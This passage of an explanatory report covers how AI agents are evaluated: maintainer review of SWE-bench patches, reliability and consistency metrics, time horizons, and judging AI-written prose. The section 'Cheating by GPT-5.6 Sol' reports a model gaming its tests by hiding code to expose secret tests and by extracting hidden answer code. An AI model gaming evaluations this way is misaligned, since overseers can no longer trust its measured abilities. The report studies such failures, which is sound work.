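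Three of the researchers wrote a marking scheme for each question, which took about 12 hours per question. For the lookup question, an answer starts with seven points. It loses one if it leaves out that this program never looks up a missing entry, and two if it wrongly treats missing entries as a real danger. In every scheme, a false statement loses more points than an omission. This makes sense because a programmer may act on a false statement, but can ask a follow-up question if information is missing.

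The team put each question to 20 models three times and marked all the answers by hand. Grok 4 scored highest, at 69.3%, and the average was 60.2%, most of it partial credit. No model earned full marks in all three attempts on more than two of the 15 questions. On average, the models included false information in their answers to 58.3% of the questions. o3, one of the better models overall, did so on 10 of the 15.

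With so few questions, the ranking means little, and Grok 4 was significantly better than only the seven weakest models. Full marks also required mentioning everything the markers thought relevant, which a helpful colleague might not do either. The errors are more worrying than the omissions, because a wrong explanation doesn't cause a crash that would reveal the mistake, and people who ask for an explanation usually don't already understand the code. These models are from 2025, and the newest ones may do better.

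### METR's maintainer study

A maintainer who reads a patch can notice many problems that tests don't detect, such as code that duplicates an existing function or that nobody else will be able to follow. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published the most direct comparison so far between maintainers' judgements and test results. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues.

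The patches came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a side check. Maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, much as they would in normal work, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

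Maintainers disagree with one another, so to make the comparison fair, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to something they would merge, so they didn't think the rejected ones were bad. But because about a third of the patches that once passed review failed it the second time, no agent could reasonably be expected to reach 100%.

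METR adjusted for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68%. An agent whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks therefore scores 50%, meaning that it does half as well as the human patches did. Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

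METR also summarises the result by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. This is consistent with a 24-point gap, because the half is a share of passing patches and the 24 points are a difference across all tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of research on whether machine-written fixes are correct, warns that studies often use different denominators, so readers can't compare their percentages directly.

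The 68% is the least certain number in the calculation. It is based on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points at 54% and grow to about 29 at 80%. The gap is substantial in either case, and it appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

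#### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, it fixed the reported problem but broke other code, or it did not fix the problem even though it passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many tasks that had previously failed, but with badly written code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

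METR repeated its analysis with a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' success rate was still only about half their pass rate on the tests. The gap therefore doesn't consist only of patches that fell just short, which partly answers the objection that complaints about style are trivial because an agent can fix them in a minute when asked.

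A stronger objection is that each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review, sometimes several times. METR accepts this and says the study does not show a limit on what agents can do. With better instructions or a round of comments, many of the rejected patches might have become acceptable. But when people use an agent in practice, someone has to write those comments, and the benchmark score doesn't include the time that takes.

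#### How realistic the reviews were

Other features of the design could have moved the result either way. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request) because METR had to use old copies of the projects. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them trust the patches more. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. On the other hand, a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged, or guessed from its style that a patch came from an AI.

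METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many of the tests are unfair. METR checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a maintainer would have accepted a patch that failed the tests. But OpenAI looked at the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, while METR's 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a later check. A patch can also be functionally correct, which is what OpenAI's engineers checked for, and still not be good enough to merge. If METR did miss some wrongly failed patches, the real gap is a little smaller than it reported.

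METR's finding about change over time is much less certain. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the gap is shrinking or growing with newer agents.

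METR ran a similar study in 2025, testing a single model on 18 tasks, but did its own code review instead of asking maintainers. Those tasks were far larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a trend.

### Newer models and current benchmarks

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The closest thing to a repeat with later models is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, the maker of Devin, released in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed what they would require before merging a patch. A patch that misses any requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all gets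 a score based on its overall quality.

In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. The code fails the maintainer's criteria because, if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, the later lines will go to the wrong place.

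Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models Cognition tested, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores suggest that METR's conclusion still held in mid-2026, but Cognition picked the tasks to be difficult, and the scores are not acceptance rates. They come from tests, size limits and an AI judge, without a maintainer reading each patch. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and it keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them as OpenAI checked SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers making a fresh attempt, which is a serious omission because METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches they saw.

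Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and the revised version gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to compare harnesses and study patches, where its age matters less. Some companies have built tests from their own work. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has agents rewrite the unreliable collaboration system of one of the company's products. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96 on the same task. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, and its predecessor Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. The improvement is large, but the benchmark has only one task, so the result is closer to a scored demonstration than to an estimate of reliability.

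### What happens to real pull requests

Maintainers of public projects now decide on agents' pull requests every day, so researchers can count how many are merged. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects merged 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of human ones. When a reviewer had approved the fix, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without an approval, projects merged only 12% of agents' fixes but 61% of human ones. Some of the people in this second group may have been trusted members who could merge their own work, in which case the overall gap exaggerates the difference in quality.

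A project's rules also affect the figures. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel requires contributors to label AI-assisted work and that the Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions, whose authors have not read the generated code. Under such a ban, a maintainer may reject a patch that works. METR avoided this problem by not telling its reviewers where the patches came from.

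Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether code is good. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 of the agents' merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered a real improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The same agent wrote about 70% of those fixes. Agents' pull requests may differ from human ones in size or difficulty, so the comparison can't show that agents cause the extra repairs. But maintainers do miss problems, and when they merged these changes they had little to indicate which ones would need fixing.

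### Research judged by the people who asked the question

The difference between passing tests and doing good work is largest when nobody can write a test in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two research papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

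Earlier projects had submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. Kirgis and colleagues distrust that method, partly because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. They also object that acceptance depends too much on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

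Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional money for computing and full access to the web. Both did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed technical help only with a bug in their harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

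The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on changing data, objected that its agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers were longer than the conference allows. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting, and they thought the agents' early ideas resembled their own.

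Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers are co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and got similar failures, so the first harness is less likely to have been the cause. They published the reviews so that other experts can dispute them.

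The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The persona agent ran some stronger experiments requested in its first review. But neither agent rethought the premise of its data or methods, and both answered the most serious criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. It is unclear whether this AI reviewer can recognise good research, because neither paper was good and it may reject everything. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

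## Repeating the same task

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task. This is enough to estimate an average success rate, but not to show whether an assistant that completed a task once would complete it again. Assistants A and B from the opening section both average eight successes in ten, but A always fails the same two tasks, while B has an 80% chance of success on each task. One run through the tasks can't distinguish them, but a second usually can. A repeats its results exactly, whereas B's two results on a given task agree only 68% of the time (0.8² for two successes plus 0.2² for two failures), so the chance that they agree on all ten tasks is about 2%.

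Language models can respond differently to the same prompt partly because they normally choose each next word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable word, so in theory it should repeat itself. In practice, small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the provider's servers are, can change which of two almost equally probable words it chooses. If that change leads an agent to open a different file at step three, its result may be completely different by step thirty.

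### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they repeated every task five times to measure it. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

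Their main measure of consistency is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Assistant A always succeeds on eight tasks (p = 1) and always fails on the other two (p = 0). Every task scores 1, so A's overall score is 1. Assistant B has p = 0.8 on every task and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An assistant that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The score also equals twice the chance that two runs of the same task agree, minus one. For B, that chance is 0.68, and 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

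These values assume that the evaluator knows p. With five runs, B will sometimes succeed all five times on a task by luck and score 1 on it. Its expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because estimating p from K runs adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the score on average. A's score stays the same because its results never vary. Using only five runs therefore inflates an inconsistent assistant's score on average and makes the gap between it and a consistent one look smaller than it is.

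The formula dates from the version of the paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The February preprint used a different formula, in which readers found a mistake. The widely shared range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency predates the correction. It comes from *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan.

An assistant that fails every task every time also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they reliably got them wrong. This measure depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An assistant that averages 80% can't score below 0.36, which is B's score, and one that averages 95% can't score below 0.81.

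The team also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and that their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Whether this variation matters depends on the work. A company that pays by the token needs predictable costs, but a fiction-writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use. Variety of this kind doesn't lower outcome consistency, because five different stories can all be successes.

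### Robustness

Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under changed conditions by the ordinary success rate and cap the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. In one test, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. In another, they changed the format of the data, such as writing a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". In the third, they had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing capitals and typos.

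Most models handled the faults and the new formats well. Rewording the tasks hurt performance more, though the effect varied by model and benchmark. Most leading models did only slightly worse on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The team suggests that a customer-service task allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On an open web search, the same misreading can send the agent looking for the wrong thing, and each later step adds to the error.

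The rewordings are not always neutral. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewordings asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. If many rewordings help like this, the test understates how sensitive the models are to wording.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to work with if it warns the user when it has probably failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Researchers have more sophisticated methods, but some need access to a model's internal calculations, which the companies don't offer to ordinary customers.

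Suppose an agent completes seven of ten tasks. The table compares three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 95% on every task | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 95% on the successes, 30% on the failures | 0.125 | 1 | 0.03 |

To find the calibration error, an evaluator groups the tasks by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size. In the last row, the agent's stated confidence was 5 points too low on seven tasks and 30 points too high on three, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125.

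Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Ties conventionally count as half, so an agent that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score and the calibration error each from 1 so that higher numbers are better throughout.

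The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which three outputs to check. The agent in the last row is less well calibrated but much more useful, because a user who checks only the outputs given less than 50% will catch every failure without checking any successes.

Calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds overall, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. It is still poor on τ-bench, where every agent was severely overconfident. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has improved less. It has generally risen in newer models on τ-bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 stated confidence that helped even modestly in deciding which results to trust. On GAIA, most models' confidence gave some indication of which answers were right,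 but newer models did no better than older ones, and some did worse.

Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. If an agent solves a task and reports 95% confidence, but the answer key is wrong, an evaluator will record a confident failure. Calibration was noticeably better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks a rule during a task and how much harm that could do. For example, an airline agent might skip an identity check or refund more than the customer paid. The team had GPT-4o check the record of each run for violations, then weighted the worst violation in each task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the safety score, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations and subtracted the result from 1.

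Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. But averaging can hide a serious risk. An agent that makes a minor slip in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that does something disastrous in 2.5% of them. The team therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and recommends treating it as a separate requirement. The results also depend on an AI judge from 2024, much older than the models behind the agents, and the team acknowledges that this judge may be unreliable.

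### Rising accuracy and slower gains in reliability

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models from the three companies had similar results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always pick the same one.

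The score rose slowly partly because of how the team built it. Resistance to faults and to new formats makes up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, so that part had little room to grow. The results for consistency and discrimination don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that reliability has lagged.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy. In their summary for general readers, they estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They also admit that reliability could be improving quickly even if it lags behind accuracy, since a straight line through their results would reach full reliability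 in about three years. They doubt that progress will follow a straight line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't test it.

Neither benchmark tests software repair or essay writing, so applying these results to coding and writing assistants is an inference. The same models run those assistants, which is a reason to expect similar weaknesses. But a coding agent can often run tests and correct itself. The differences between GAIA and τ-bench also show how much the results depend on the type of task. The team used only one harness per benchmark, and neither was a commercial coding product such as Claude Code.

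### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), the analysis that Jarmak cites, provides some of the missing evidence on code. Mehta ran each of four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple harness, and recorded how often the agent submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five patches submitted and none passing |
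|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

For every model, most tasks either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. The agents were therefore more like assistant A than assistant B, and rerunning them helped less than would be expected from their average success rates. If GPT-5 had a 44% chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, but the actual figure was 58%.

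These results also show why consistency is not evidence of correctness. The 33 tasks that Llama 4 failed every time are enough to give it an outcome consistency of at least 0.66. Claude solved more than three times as many tasks, and the tasks on which it always passed or always submitted a failing patch give it at least 0.68. Someone who reran Llama 4 and saw the same outcome each time might find that reassuring. Gemini's failures were easier to notice, because it often ran out of steps without submitting anything.

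One task concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user adds a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy silently converts it to another type, and the correct fix is to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. It did this in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way but took only about seven steps.

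Mehta argues that such failures come from a fixed misreading, because an agent's five wrong patches for a task resemble one another far more than its patches for different tasks do. That comparison is weak, since any two patches for the same bug tend to change the same part of the same file. His more persuasive finding is that the five patches are also more alike than those from tasks where an agent never succeeded and sometimes gave up. This second comparison excludes GPT-5, which never gave up.

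Another possible cause is the tests themselves. A test that demands an unstated detail, like those OpenAI found in this benchmark, would fail a sensible patch every time. Mehta's 50 tasks included eight that none of the four models solved in any run, and these may be a mix of hard tasks and unfair ones. Mehta acknowledges that passing the tests is an imperfect measure of a correct fix, and his count of silent failures probably includes a few patches that worked.

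Asking the models to take more care made little difference. When Mehta told GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing any code, its success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8%. When he told GPT-5 to write a failing test first, its success rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five failing patches fell from 19 to 16. In a separate experiment on ten tasks, he applied the correct fix before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to do nothing, yet each of the four models edited the working code in at least 60% of runs.

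#### The trouble with reliability@k

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose reliability@k, a measure for coding agents. It applies the usual pass@k calculation to whole runs, and a run succeeds only if it passes every test. They introduced it to correct the error of counting each test as a separate attempt. For example, an agent that makes one attempt and passes four of ten tests has failed, but entering ten attempts and four successes into the formula gives a pass@5 of 98%. Passing two of five tests gives 100%, although the agent passed the same share of tests.

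The error is worth avoiding, but Jiang and colleagues demonstrate it only in their own evaluation software, so its frequency elsewhere is unknown. Their main comparison uses simulated agents, whose scores fall from about 0.97 to between 0 and 0.12 after the correction.

The name "reliability@k" is also misleading, because the measure uses the pass@k formula, which gives full credit for one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds in four of eight runs, every set of five of those runs contains a success, so its reliability@5 is 1. The estimate of pass^5, the chance that five attempts all succeed, is 0. Jiang and colleagues say they want to know whether an engineer can run an agent once and have it work, but reliability@k measures this only when k is 1.

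Their small trial with real software is more informative. Claude Code attempted each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks once, without permission to run commands. Its patches passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but resolved only one task. One failure was on the Astropy task that Claude and GPT-5 had misread for Mehta. The patch passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but neither of the two tests of the fix. An agent can therefore pass nearly all of a project's tests without fixing the problem it was given.

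In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran the same Claude model under two names in its standing instructions. It scored 0.99 on reliability@5 under one name and 0.79 under the other. The experiment used only ten tasks, so one or two of them could account for the difference, but the result suggests that coding agents may share the sensitivity to wording seen on GAIA.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

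How capable an agent seems depends on the success rate people demand of it. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

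METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets this figure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the code well might finish it sooner.

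On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made the horizon almost eleven times shorter. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over longer periods, but they can differ over shorter ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noted that the 80% horizon of leading models had stayed between 27 and 32 minutes since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model slightly older than Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon had grown.

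Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer completely. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is extended, it reaches 99% at tasks that take a person about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the limits of the curve more than the agent's ability.

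A 50% horizon also does not show whether the agent resembles assistant A or assistant B. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

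#### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

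| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user, because a program that passes the tests by finding the answers doesn't do the job. But it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and it may skew the result because a model may cheat most on tasks that it can't otherwise solve. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its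 conclusions.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a team runs an agent on the same task 20 times and it succeeds every time. If its true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. At a 14% failure rate, an agent that runs the task every night would fail about once a week.

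| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If every trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the plausible failure rate, which is 15% for 20 trials and 1% for 300. One failure in 20 trials raises that limit to 22%. A team would need about 3,000 trials with no failures to support the 99.9% success rate that Rabanser and colleagues set as a minimum for unsupervised high-stakes work.

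The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. A team that runs one task twenty times can estimate the failure rate on that task but learns very little about others. Someone who ran assistant A five times on each of ten tasks would have 50 results but know nothing more about its average success than after the first ten. A team that wants to know how an agent will handle varied work should therefore use most of its trials on different tasks, with a few repeats to see whether the same tasks fail each time. If the agent will do the same job every night, the team should repeat that job, and start the trials again when the provider changes the model.

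## Judging written text

Counting successes is harder for prose than for code, because an evaluator can check only part of what matters. If a council officer asks an assistant for a 600-word briefing on closing a library, she can check its length, figures, citations and coverage of the options, but she has to judge whether the argument is fair and whether councillors will keep reading. If she supplied notes or a draft, she can also compare the briefing with them line by line to see whether it keeps her meaning, but she still has to judge whether a new phrase changes the point.

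Evaluators may ask readers to compare two texts without knowing who wrote them. They may also score a text against a list of requirements (a rubric), trace its claims to sources, or measure how much of the assistant's wording the writer keeps.

### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had two groups of readers judge the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. For each of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, three of these writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating the author. The writers and models all worked from the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style and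 outline of the excerpt's content. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt.

The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then judged the pairs. No writer judged their own work, and nobody told the readers which excerpt was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer imitation. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and all had to explain their choices in two or three sentences.

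In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They left out the passages that the excerpts were meant to imitate. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the AI excerpt.

| | Quality, trained writers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained writers | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
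| Prompted models | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models follow from its odds ratios. The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. A 74% preference becomes an odds ratio of about 8, because the calculation divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same pairs, instead counts the majority verdict on each pair. By that count, trained writers preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, compared with 44.0% for general readers. Articles that report "an eightfold preference", "83%" and "73%" may therefore be describing the same result.

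The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 for the quality of the prompted pairs and the general readers scored 0.08. The general readers' preference for AI is therefore an average of widely differing tastes. One friend's preference between two versions of a letter is a poor guide to how other people will react.

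Trained writers may agree more because they have learned to notice the same faults. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the more likely it rated an excerpt to be machine-written, the less often trained writers chose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. The program flagged only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, and the link largely disappeared. Some of the trained writers may therefore have recognised unlabelled AI text in the first round, which would make the test less blind for them than for the general readers.

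Knowing the source changes how people treat a text. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people edited abstracts of scientific papers. When editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract was AI-written, the share of their editing that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that only substituted words rose by 19.

The first row of the table is more relevant to someone using an ordinary chat assistant, since few people fine-tune a model on an author's complete works. In that row, whether AI writes well depends on whose opinion matters for the text, and a novelist submitting to a literary magazine has different readers from a shop writing product descriptions. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may please trained writers more. The second row is based on only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human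 ones, and none of the excerpts was long enough to show whether a model could sustain a plot or an argument.

### Experts and AI judges on professional documents

Experts can disagree just as much about factual writing. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports written by AI agents, with five experts judging each pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

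The figures can't show that the AI judge is better than the experts. If every expert had a 70% chance of picking the better report, two of them would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that was always right would agree with each of them only 70% of the time. When experts disagree this much, we can't use their verdicts to tell a good automatic judge from a perfect one. With ten pairs, we can hardly tell a good judge from a mediocre one either, because the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

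High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on the quality that matters most. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney scored AI-drafted patents on five qualities, and an AI judge scored the same drafts five times each. The overall correlation between their scores was 0.717, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. For the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects, the correlation was only 0.103. The judge's average score for claim strength was almost the same as the attorney's, but it gave high scores to different drafts, so it would have been almost no help to an inventor choosing the draft with the strongest claims. Only one attorney took part, so some of the disagreement may reflect that attorney's preferences.

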